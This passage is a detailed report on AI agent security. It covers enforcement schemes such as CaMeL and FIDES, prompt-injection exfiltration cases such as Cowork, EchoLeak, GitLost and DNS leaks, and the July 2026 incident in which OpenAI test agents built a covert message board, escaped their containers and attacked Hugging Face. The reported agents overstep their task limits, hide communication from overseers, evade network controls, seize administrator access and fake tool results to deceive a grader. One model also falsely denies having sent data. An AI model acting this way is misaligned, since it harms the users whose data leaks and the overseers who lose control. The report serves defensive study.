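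Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together, even if each agent follows its own rules. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetches the records, which contain an attacker's instruction to email them to an outside address. The coordinator passes the summary to a third agent in a message such as "Send this summary to Julie". The third agent treats the whole message, including the attacker's instruction, as a trusted request from its user and writes a program that also sends the email.

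Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tried 949 attacks on each of five models in a version of AgentDojo with several agents per task. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. They set no data policies, so the reductions come only from keeping the plan fixed.

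On 112 industrial-maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by less than one more. These losses usually occurred because the model had to write its program before it saw any data. The program could not add a step if a result showed that the task needed one. In other cases, an agent returned data for the wrong machine or dates, and the program continued anyway.

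### One injected instruction under three rules

Suppose the laptop agent reads a public bug report containing an instruction to post the latest commit as a comment, "so that others can reproduce the problem". The commit contains private source code, and the bug tracker belongs to the code host, which is on the company's allowlist. Three kinds of rule handle this instruction differently.

| Rule | Effect on the injected comment | Legitimate work it also stops |
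|---|---|---|
| Destination: only the registry and the code host | Allows it, because the code host is listed | Reading a documentation website |
| Operation: read bug reports and push to one private branch | Blocks it, because comments are not permitted | Telling the reporter that a fix is ready |
| Data label: only staff may read private code | Blocks it, because anyone can read the tracker | Quoting one harmless line of code to the reporter |

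All three would block the earlier version of the attack, in which the commit went to an unlisted server. If the developer wants the agent to reply to bug reports, the operation rule loses its advantage, because it must then permit comments and does not check what they contain. The data-label rule would still block the leak, as long as someone has labelled the code correctly and recorded that the tracker is public.

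Integrity labels create a larger problem for this agent because the bug report is untrusted, and a strict policy would not let an agent that has read it push a fix. FIDES could have a quarantined model pick the type of bug from a list, but fixing a bug usually requires more detail. The company would probably have to exempt pushes to a branch that a person reviews.

A policy can also combine labels. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a reference monitor that blocks an email after determining that it contains a secret and depends on untrusted text. A rule that blocks only when both conditions hold would still let a user send confidential material on purpose.

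### What a 100% block rate shows

A rule that blocks a request blocks it every time, whatever prompt led to it. ceLLMate's 12 blocked scripts are therefore stronger evidence than 12 failed prompt injections would be, because rewording a prompt can't get those operations past a working rule. The scripts don't show what happens when an operation is missing from the sitemap. Repeating a blocked attack adds little, so only new kinds of attack test a fixed rule further.

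The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Meng and colleagues left out their benchmark's attacks on Reddit, most of which were attempts to post phishing messages or harassment. Those tasks permitted commenting, so ceLLMate would have let the attacks through. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, but a company has to label its data without knowing where the next attack will appear.

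A report of zero successful attacks can also depend on what counts as a success. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases for all their agents and reclassified them, sometimes because the policy allowed the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link. Their count of zero means that no attack broke the policy, but an attacker could still achieve a goal that the policy allowed.

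Weak attacks can also produce a perfect score. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent test without CaMeL, so this benchmark cannot show whether CaMeL improves that model's security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the result as immunity, because attackers who adapt have had some success against every leading model in a large public competition.

Finally, the software that applies a rule may contain errors. CaMeL's interpreter can mark a value as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition, and multi-CaMeL inherits the flaw. The policy itself may also be wrong. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that none of the enforcement mechanisms dealt with mistakes by the person who writes the policy.

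### Written and enforced rules on the same tasks

The tests of FIDES and CaMeL run the same tasks with and without enforcement, so they measure what enforcement adds to a model's ordinary defences but don't compare it with putting the same rule in the prompt. That comparison would need two groups of agents facing the same tasks and attacks, one with the rule in the prompt and the other with the rule enforced.

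A system called PCAS may come closest to the missing comparison between policies in a prompt and the same policies enforced outside the model. It turns policies into rules that a reference monitor applies to each action. Uchibeke reports that PCAS raised compliance with policies from 48% to 93% across several leading models, and that no run under the monitor violated a policy. The remaining 7% were presumably failures of another kind, such as unfinished tasks. The experiment makes the missing comparison if the models without PCAS had the same policies in their prompts, but Uchibeke doesn't explain in the summary how those models received the policies.

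Results from separate studies cannot fill the gap because the tasks, models and sources of pressure were different. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 4 of 49 runs despite a written limit, while in another study multi-CaMeL stopped all 949 attacks on each model. The enforced designs are also hard to rank. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation and access-control designs on a shared benchmark.

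### Penetration tests of two agent products

Research prototypes show what enforcement can do, but commercial products may lack it. In 2025, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent systems with the developers' knowledge. They report in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) that both systems let them run commands of their choice on the machines that hosted the agents.

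The first product fixes bugs on GitHub, much like the laptop agent. When a developer adds a tag to a bug report, the assistant copies the repository and looks for the cause. The testers hid instructions in an empty link in the report, so the model could read them but a person viewing the report could not see them. A filter permitted only certain shell commands and banned some of their options. It blocked the best-known way to make the `find` command start another program, but missed a less familiar option that did the same.

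The testers used this gap to open a remote shell, which let them type commands from an outside server. The agent's container could also reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories. The development team had treated the tag as the user's consent to anything the agent did, although the user could not see the hidden instructions.

Filters that match command text often have such gaps. Rashidi describes a study that collected 1,709 lists of banned commands from GitHub and had a language model look for ways around them. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable.

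The second product lets customers build their own agents and includes a tool that runs Python code. When the testers asked for code to open a remote shell, the model recognised that it might be unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also ran customers' code without involving the model, so safety training could not have helped. The container placed no limits on outgoing connections and few on requests to the operating system. It held security certificates and internal addresses, and files remained between sessions, so one customer might have found another's data.

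Eykholt and colleagues also examined the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It could run tools in containers, but its main session ran without a sandbox by default and with the user's own privileges. A malicious instruction could in theory lead the agent to change its own settings and turn off its protections.

The team recommends treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted. The agent should run under a low-privilege account, with kernel-enforced isolation and outgoing connections only to listed destinations. Developers should remove secrets from the agent's environment and tie each tool's permissions to the user, repository and task. They should also log the agent's own steps, because existing monitoring did not flag malicious activity from a trusted internal service.

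An egress allowlist would have blocked the remote shells, as long as the testers' server was not on it. It would not have stopped another attack on the GitHub assistant, in which the testers put false error messages in a bug report. The assistant changed its copy of the code to match the error messages and then recommended a fix for a fault that did not exist.

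## Case reports of data leaving through an approved destination

An egress allowlist stops an agent from contacting an attacker's server, but the agent can still send data to the attacker through an approved service that the attacker also uses. Since 2025, security researchers have documented such leaks in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, GitHub, Amazon and OpenAI. The researchers demonstrated most of these leaks on their own accounts, which proves that data could leave this way but not that criminals used the route.

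### The Claude Cowork file upload

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, runs code in a VM that can access only the folder the user has chosen and connect to only a short list of domains. The list has to include `api.anthropic.com`, the programming interface (API) through which software uses Anthropic's models, because Cowork cannot work without it. The same API stores files for customers. The API key in each request, a secret string that identifies a customer, determines which account receives an uploaded file.

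In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, a security company published an attack that used these facts. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes five steps:

1. The user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user adds a file from the internet that looks like a skill, a set of instructions for a particular kind of task. It also contains hidden text from the attacker, including the attacker's own API key.
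3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, and Claude reads the hidden text.
4. Claude follows the hidden instructions and uploads a large file from the folder to Anthropic's API, using the attacker's key.
5. The attacker finds the file, a loan estimate with personal details, in their own Anthropic account.

Cowork did not ask the user to approve any of this. The demonstration used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but PromptArmor also got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to send customer records out through the same route.

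The egress proxy found the destination on its list and forwarded the request, as Anthropic had configured it to do. No request reached an unlisted server, so the boundary's guarantee held. In the same account, Anthropic writes that the sandbox worked perfectly and that the proxy was the component that failed. Both descriptions are fair, because the proxy applied its rule correctly, but the rule was not enough to achieve the real aim of keeping the user's files away from other people.

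Anthropic already knew about the weakness because the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it on 25 October 2025. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the same attack on the code sandbox in the claude.ai chat service, where the "Package managers only" setting included the API on its default allowlist. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its reporting programme, then reversed that decision five days later and blamed a mistake in its process.

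The classification matters because a model safety issue calls for better training, while a network flaw calls for a better rule at the boundary, which Anthropic eventually built. Training did offer some protection here. Claude repeatedly refused Rehberger's instructions because the API key in them looked suspicious, until he disguised their purpose.

One upload by this route could hold 30 megabytes, far more than a covert channel could carry in practice.

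### What an allowlist entry grants

Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations. After the disclosure, it decided that an entry is better understood as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function available at that domain. Cowork needed the API only to send text to the model, but the entry also allowed file uploads to any customer's account.

The laptop agent's allowlist entry for the code host therefore also covers public comments, build jobs and, depending on the developer's account, new public repositories. If the code host adds functions later, the agent gains them without anyone editing the allowlist.

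#### Tying requests to the session

Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside Cowork's VM that intercepts and inspects traffic to the API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that VM for that session, so it rejects the attacker's key. The token is a tenant-bound credential, which works for only one tenant, or customer, of a shared service. Rehberger had proposed the same restriction in October 2025. The proxy also blocks headers that would make the API fetch something from another server.

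Anthropic's servers could not make this check, because nothing in the request shows that it came from a VM working for someone other than the attacker. They receive a valid key and a file, just as they would from the attacker's own computer. A firewall on the office network could identify the laptop but not the program sending the request, and the user may have other software that legitimately uses a different key. Inside the VM, all the traffic belongs to one session with one legitimate credential, so the proxy only has to compare tokens.

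Because the check runs inside the VM, an agent that gained full administrative control there could presumably tamper with the proxy. A check outside the VM would prevent this. The fix also protects only one domain. Rehberger thought other domains on the claude.ai sandbox's default list might allow similar leaks, and each would need a check suited to how that service identifies its customers.

### Approved services that contact other servers

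The attacker in the Cowork case had an account at the approved service, whereas in EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the approved service contacted the attacker's server. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's documents. It could not send email itself, but the user's browser displayed its answers and automatically loaded any images in them.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how the attack got past a separate defence at each step:

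1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier does not flag it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows its instructions and puts confidential details into a web address in its answer. A filter that removes outside links misses the format of this one.
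3. The address is for an image, so the browser requests it without a click from the user.
4. The browser loads images only from approved domains. One of them belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web content on request. The browser contacts Teams, and Teams contacts the attacker's server with the confidential details in the address.

On the graph of transitive reach, the browser's allowlist contained the Teams service, which had an arrow to almost any server on the internet.

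Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not need to act, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5.

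Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to take data from an AI system in commercial use. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison (2025) sees it as an extended version of attacks already found in a dozen products.

A similar leak appeared in Copilot a year later. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that begins when an employee clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft address containing the attacker's instructions. Copilot searches the employee's mailbox and puts what it finds into an image address. Microsoft's safeguard for making such images harmless ran only after the answer was complete, but the browser loaded the image while the answer was still arriving. This time Bing relayed the data, because it was on the allowlist and its image search fetches pictures from any address a user supplies.

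The demonstration took only an email's subject line, but subject lines sometimes contain login codes. Microsoft has since patched SearchLeak. The EchoLeak repair evidently left at least one other relay on the list, and Varonis advises companies to look for any allowed domain that fetches addresses supplied by users.

### A code host with public and private repositories

An agent can also leak data without a relay or the attacker's key if the account it uses can publish. In May 2025 Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent use a developer's GitHub account. The developer asked the agent to look at the bug reports in a public repository. One contained instructions from an attacker, and the agent followed them, reading the developer's private repositories and publishing some of their contents in a proposed change to the public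 one. Every request went to GitHub under the developer's valid credential.

The researchers told DevClass that the problem was in the architecture, not the server's code (*Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*). Developers could avoid it by checking each action, but the researchers suspected that many had chosen to always allow the agent's requests.

GitHub Agentic Workflows, available since February 2026, run agents automatically in response to events in a repository, so nobody may be present to check what they do. In *GitLost*, Levi reports an attack on one such workflow by the security company Noma in July 2026. The workflow read new bug reports, replied with public comments, and had permission to read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. An outsider only needed to post a bug report that looked like a request from a sales executive.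 The agent then copied a file from a private repository into a public comment.

The test did little damage. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma obtained one private README file. GitHub had guardrails against this behaviour, but Noma bypassed them by rewording the request.

The organisation also has to set up the dangerous combination itself. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* says a workflow cannot read other repositories unless someone adds an access token for them. But GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* says the setting for which repositories the agent may read defaults to "all" if the developer omits it. A developer who adds a broad token to give the agent access to one extra repository may therefore give it access to many more.

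GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before GitLost, warned that a hijacked agent could hide secrets in public bug reports and comments. Its first mitigation was to put the agent in a container behind a firewall. A firewall could not have stopped the GitLost comment, because posting comments on GitHub was part of the agent's job. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes another attack, in which credentials left GitHub's Copilot agent in an ordinary push to the code host, despite a network firewall.

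### Name lookups from code sandboxes

An approved destination can also be a service that nobody thought of as a destination. Two code sandboxes blocked ordinary connections but still allowed DNS lookups, which can carry data out.

One belonged to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which advertised its Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026) reported the open lookups to AWS on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, rolled it back, and decided in December to change the documentation instead, explaining that programs in the sandbox needed lookups to reach S3, Amazon's file storage service. After BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, AWS took further steps and closed the route on 15 April.

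The possible damage depended on what the sandbox could read. BeyondTrust copied out test files containing customer records and keys. A default role in Amazon's starter toolkit had permission to read every S3 file and every stored secret in the customer's account, far more access than most code sandboxes need.

The other sandbox was the one where ChatGPT runs code. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) shows how one malicious prompt could make ChatGPT send out summaries of everything the user wrote afterwards. In a demonstration with a version of ChatGPT customised as a "personal doctor", an outside server received the patient's name and the medical assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

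Check Point Research explains that the model assumed its sandbox could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a data transfer that it should refuse or raise with the user. This false assumption weakened the model's defences, as in the cybersecurity tests where Claude's prompt included a statement that it had no internet access. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished deploying its fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that there is no evidence of anyone using the flaw maliciously.

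### The lethal trifecta

These attacks have different technical causes, but they all need access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

| Case | Private data | Attacker's text | Approved destination | How the attacker got the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork | Files in the user's folder | Downloaded skill | Anthropic's API | From the attacker's own account |
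| EchoLeak | Email and company documents | Incoming email | Microsoft Teams service | Teams contacted the attacker's server |
| GitLost | Private repository | Public bug report | GitHub | From a public comment |
| ChatGPT lookups | Conversation and uploaded files | Copied prompt or customised GPT | Name lookup service | The lookup reached the attacker's name server |

An allowlist removes the third element only if no listed service is shared with strangers. Anthropic's API and GitHub stored data where strangers could read it, which makes those services storage channels in Lampson's sense. Teams and the name lookup service passed data on. An operator therefore has to check who can read what the agent leaves on each listed service and whom that service will contact on request.

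Removing any of the three elements stops this kind of attack, but an agent is often useful because it has all three. The GitLost workflow was supposed to read reports from outsiders, use knowledge from other repositories and reply in public. Levi told SC Media, in *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, that the danger comes from giving an agent permissions in private places while it takes input from public ones.

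These leaks are also hard to detect. Anthropic notes that afterwards the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Some leaks leave no trace on the company's side. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The request came from the provider's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer could miss it.

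#### A leak without an attacker

Private data can leave through a shared destination without an attack. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) reports that the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public repositories. Developers had asked agents to show reviewers what a visual change looked like. GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images to a proposed change until 1 September 2026, so the agents created public repositories, usually under the developers' personal accounts, and put the screenshots there.

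At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the images showed a utility company's billing records. The manufacturer's security team had not noticed them because the repository was outside its GitHub organisation. Glow saw the same behaviour in its lab, where Claude Code with Opus 5 published two screenshots of a test project after working out that reviewers would not see images stored in the private repository.

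Glow sells software that it says prevents such actions. It has not published how it found or counted the images, or said whether any other outsider downloaded them. Still, the images are real companies' data, while most of the demonstrations used test files. These cases also show that filtering out attackers' text would not be enough, since the agents were carrying out an ordinary request.

### Remedies and what they leave open

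Vendors and researchers have proposed fixes that each remove a different part of the route the data takes out. The table shows how four of these fixes would affect the attacks, inferred from how each attack worked rather than from tests.

| Remedy | Cowork | EchoLeak | GitLost | ChatGPT lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only the session's own credential | Blocks it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
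| Restrict methods and paths | Blocks file uploads | Blocks the Teams relay if someone has identified it | Blocks it only if the agent may not comment | No effect |
| Allow only exact addresses or names | No effect | Blocks it | No effect | Blocks it |
| Remove the private data | Defeats the user's task | Defeats most of Copilot's purpose | Blocks it | Defeats the user's task |

**Tenant-bound credentials** work when the attacker needs their own account to receive the data. The GitLost agent posted the comment with its legitimate credential, and the relays in the other two cases did not need the attacker's credential. Even in Cowork, the session token lets the agent upload files to the user's own account, which becomes a leak if someone else can read that account. Amazon's sandbox has the same issue because it still connects to S3, which stores files for many customers, so its users need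 to know whose storage the agent can write to.

**Method and path rules** limit which requests an agent can send to an approved domain. A rule could let Cowork query the model but not upload files. That would block the easiest way to leak data, but Rehberger had first considered using ordinary messages to the model, which Cowork needs to work. A `GET`-only rule would not have stopped EchoLeak or SearchLeak, because both leaked data through image requests. Path rules would have helped in Glow's cases, because an agent restricted to one existing repository could not have created a public one.

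**Exact-address rules** permit only complete addresses fixed in advance, so the agent cannot add a secret to them. According to Check Point Research, ChatGPT's web search has a similar safeguard that prevents it from sending sensitive chat content out in specially built addresses. The equivalent for name lookups is a service that resolves only listed names. These rules don't restrict the contents of an upload or a comment, and they suit an agent with a few fixed sources better than one that has to browse. The agent's choice among permitted addresses can also still serve as a slow covert channel.

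**Removing the data** is the only one of the four that works whatever route the attacker finds. GitHub's `current` setting limits the agent to the repository it is working in, so if that repository is public, a hijacked agent has no private code to publish. The same approach works less well for Cowork, because the attacker wanted the files the user had asked Claude to analyse. Anthropic advised users not to give Cowork sensitive files, but PromptArmor objected that the company also encouraged them to organise their desktops with it.

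Operators can also keep the attacker's text from reaching the agent. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that shows an agent only approved content from chosen repositories. The filter would withhold a stranger's bug report until someone approved it, so the agent could not answer new reports from strangers by itself. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft introduced a similar option to keep outside messages away from Copilot. Such filters do not block text that a trusted user brings in, such as the skill in the Cowork attack or the prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

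## Isolated agents joined by a shared service: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

An approved service can connect agents to each other as well as to the outside world. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in separate containers used an internal package service to exchange messages and then to reach the internet. With no outside attacker directing them, hundreds joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

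### The intended design

OpenAI gives each training or test run its own container, with a shell, Python and any other tools the task needs. It set the network rules separately from the container and varied them by task. In the July test, which used the hacking benchmark ExploitGym, the agents had no direct internet access.

However, agents often need to install software. OpenAI didn't want every container to contact public registries, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Containers requested packages from Artifactory, which could fetch them from outside and keep copies. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that this reduced direct contact with the internet and made installation more reliable. Many containers used the same credential for Artifactory.

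The design relied on Artifactory to use its internet connection only for fetching packages, and to carry only packages between the containers that shared it. Both assumptions were wrong. The first failed because of flaws in Artifactory, but agents could pass messages to each other even when Artifactory worked as intended.

### Messages left in the package service

The messages began during training, two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to get them through Artifactory, failed, and happened to leave a file there. On 12 May another agent needed a missing protein database. It reasoned that an agent in a different container might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, until they had a working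 message board in Artifactory.

According to OpenAI, the agents built this board using the shared credential, without exploiting a vulnerability. The board was a storage channel in Lampson's sense. Testing whether one container could connect to another would not have revealed the board, because the agents never connected to each other.

Such a channel is hard to close if a service has many places to write. In early July OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, restricted the requests that agents could make, and switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory without the old messages. On 8 July agents started putting messages in folder names instead. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes other variants. Some agents requested web pages with made-up names, and Artifactory stored the names, so even a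 read request could leave a message.

Deleting the messages also did not remove what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while the first board and a route to the internet were available. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this habit spread to improvised channels. In one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

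The messages could outlast the agents that wrote them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access.

### The route to the internet

On 9 July an agent that had broken out of its container tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then exploited flaws in Artifactory to use the service's own connection.

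The network controls worked as OpenAI had configured them. They blocked the agent's connection to an unlisted server, but Artifactory then made the connection from outside the sandbox. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) draws the general lesson that an agent able to take over a service on its allowlist can reach whatever that service can reach.

This changes how an operator should calculate transitive reach, meaning what an agent can affect through the services it may contact. In normal use, Artifactory would contact only sources of software, so a calculation based on normal requests would include only those sources. But an agent that controls Artifactory can make it contact anything Artifactory's network rules permit, which in this case included the public internet. If an agent might be able to take over a service, the operator should therefore count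 everything the service is able to contact.

### The attack of 8 to 13 July

OpenAI started the ExploitGym runs on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. Late on 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for ideas in a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

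Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. OpenAI later found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents soon worked out how to generate the answers without doing the tasks. They did not submit them because they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. Most of the agents that joined the attack at its peak hoped to find information about this grader at Hugging Face. But the grader did not exist, and the agents could have received perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had.

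On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose its files. After another agent reproduced the method and shared it, hundreds switched to the attack within hours. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers, the programs that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used Hugging Face as a shared service, exchanging commands and results with the hijacked workers through a public dataset.

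The message board made each discovery far more damaging because other agents could reuse it. Suppose 20,000 agents are running and one in 10,000 can find a way out alone. About two get out if the agents are isolated, but if one posts the method where 1,200 agents will read it, all 1,200 can use it. IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Eric Wallace as saying that one agent "can leave the door open for other agents". An estimate of blast radius for a single agent does not include this effect.

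Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

### Warnings in May, June and July

OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour before the attack:

- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
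- **26 June:** Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.
- **4 and 5 July:** The agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. Investigators found that someone had taken administrator control, and OpenAI shut the service down.

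OpenAI blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access and brought a rebuilt Artifactory online on 6 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had solved the problem. Incident response leaders did not realise that the message board existed or what it meant. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service just after midnight on 8 July.

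OpenAI learned of its part in the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led investigators at OpenAI to Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored outside the company. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in.

The warnings weaken any claim that nobody could have foreseen the July attack. They also show the limits of repairing one flaw at a time, which did not address the agents' habit, by July, of searching Artifactory for new ways to communicate and get out.

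### What the agents wrote about the limits of their task

Each agent's ExploitGym instructions were to attack a particular target through a particular flaw. Early reports did not establish whether the agents understood that they were going beyond them. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

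Transcripts of the agents' reasoning contradict this. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs that agents understood their behaviour was unintended. Agents often wrote that it was unintended, and the investigators found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

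A few agents held back. One refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner for access, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). Such objections rarely changed what agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some saw no way to report the problem and did not look for one.

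The counts are approximate, but the agents' own statements about scope are direct evidence. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse it. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked while testing ways to deceive the grader.

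Instructions limiting scope were clearly not enough for these agents. OpenAI had given them a more basic system prompt than its customers' agents receive, and a later OpenAI experiment suggests that the customer version would have made such attacks much rarer.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access is not enough if an agent can reach and exploit something that offers a "transitive path" out, such as a shared service, a cloud system or a private network link. It first cut the containers off from Artifactory and then removed it from that research environment. Its wider plan had three main parts:

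- **Two network layers.** One set of controls surrounds each sandbox and a separate set surrounds the cluster, the group of machines on which the sandboxes run.
- **Fewer and safer shared services.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing each service that high-risk agents can still reach.
- **A boundary that agents cannot change.** Neither an agent nor a service it has taken over should be able to create a new route out.

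The attack on OpenAI's own systems shows why the boundary needs this protection. On 19 July, agents that had gained control of part of the company's cloud environment created public load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to servers. The load balancers may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. A boundary that agents can change in this way fails Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor, that nobody can tamper with it.

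OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets the goal that compromising one workload or one supporting service should not by itself give access to the internet. The company says meeting its new security standards has brought great cost and delays to its research.

A second layer of defense can make escape much less likely. Suppose ten services remain connected to the outside and each has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that an agent can use to get out. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the agent must also defeat a separate firewall, with another independent 10% chance of success, the total falls to 6.5%. But the firewall adds nothing if it has to let the service contact any server, as Artifactory could, because the agent then needs only the flaw in the service.

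#### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI next built what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of web pages and applications where models can practise browsing without touching live sites. A research model got out of it on 20 September.

Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the model's task was to identify the author of a blog post. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and the model failed to reach search engines directly. It then found that the environment's DNS service forwarded lookups outside, and used those lookups to send questions to a public chatbot. Other code sandboxes had left the same kind of service open.

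A monitor detected the behaviour in less than 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and someone cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. It also limited lookups to approved names and added blocks in two independent layers.

#### How training runs now

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company strengthened the offline environment and used its own models to attack it. The environment still has some outside connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and that its test agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services" that gave the agents limited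 internet access. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened network rules. Outside evaluators caution that they have not checked all the fixes, according to Diario TI.

The same tests covered communication between isolated agents. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) describes agents in separate virtual machines, with no network link or shared writable file, that exchanged secrets by affecting and measuring the speed of hardware they shared. These are covert channels of the kind Lampson described in 1973. OpenAI had asked the agents to communicate, and in most of the tests it also pointed them to the channel or gave them a protocol. Most of the channels were slow and hard to use, so they could hardly have carried the large files that agents exchanged in July.

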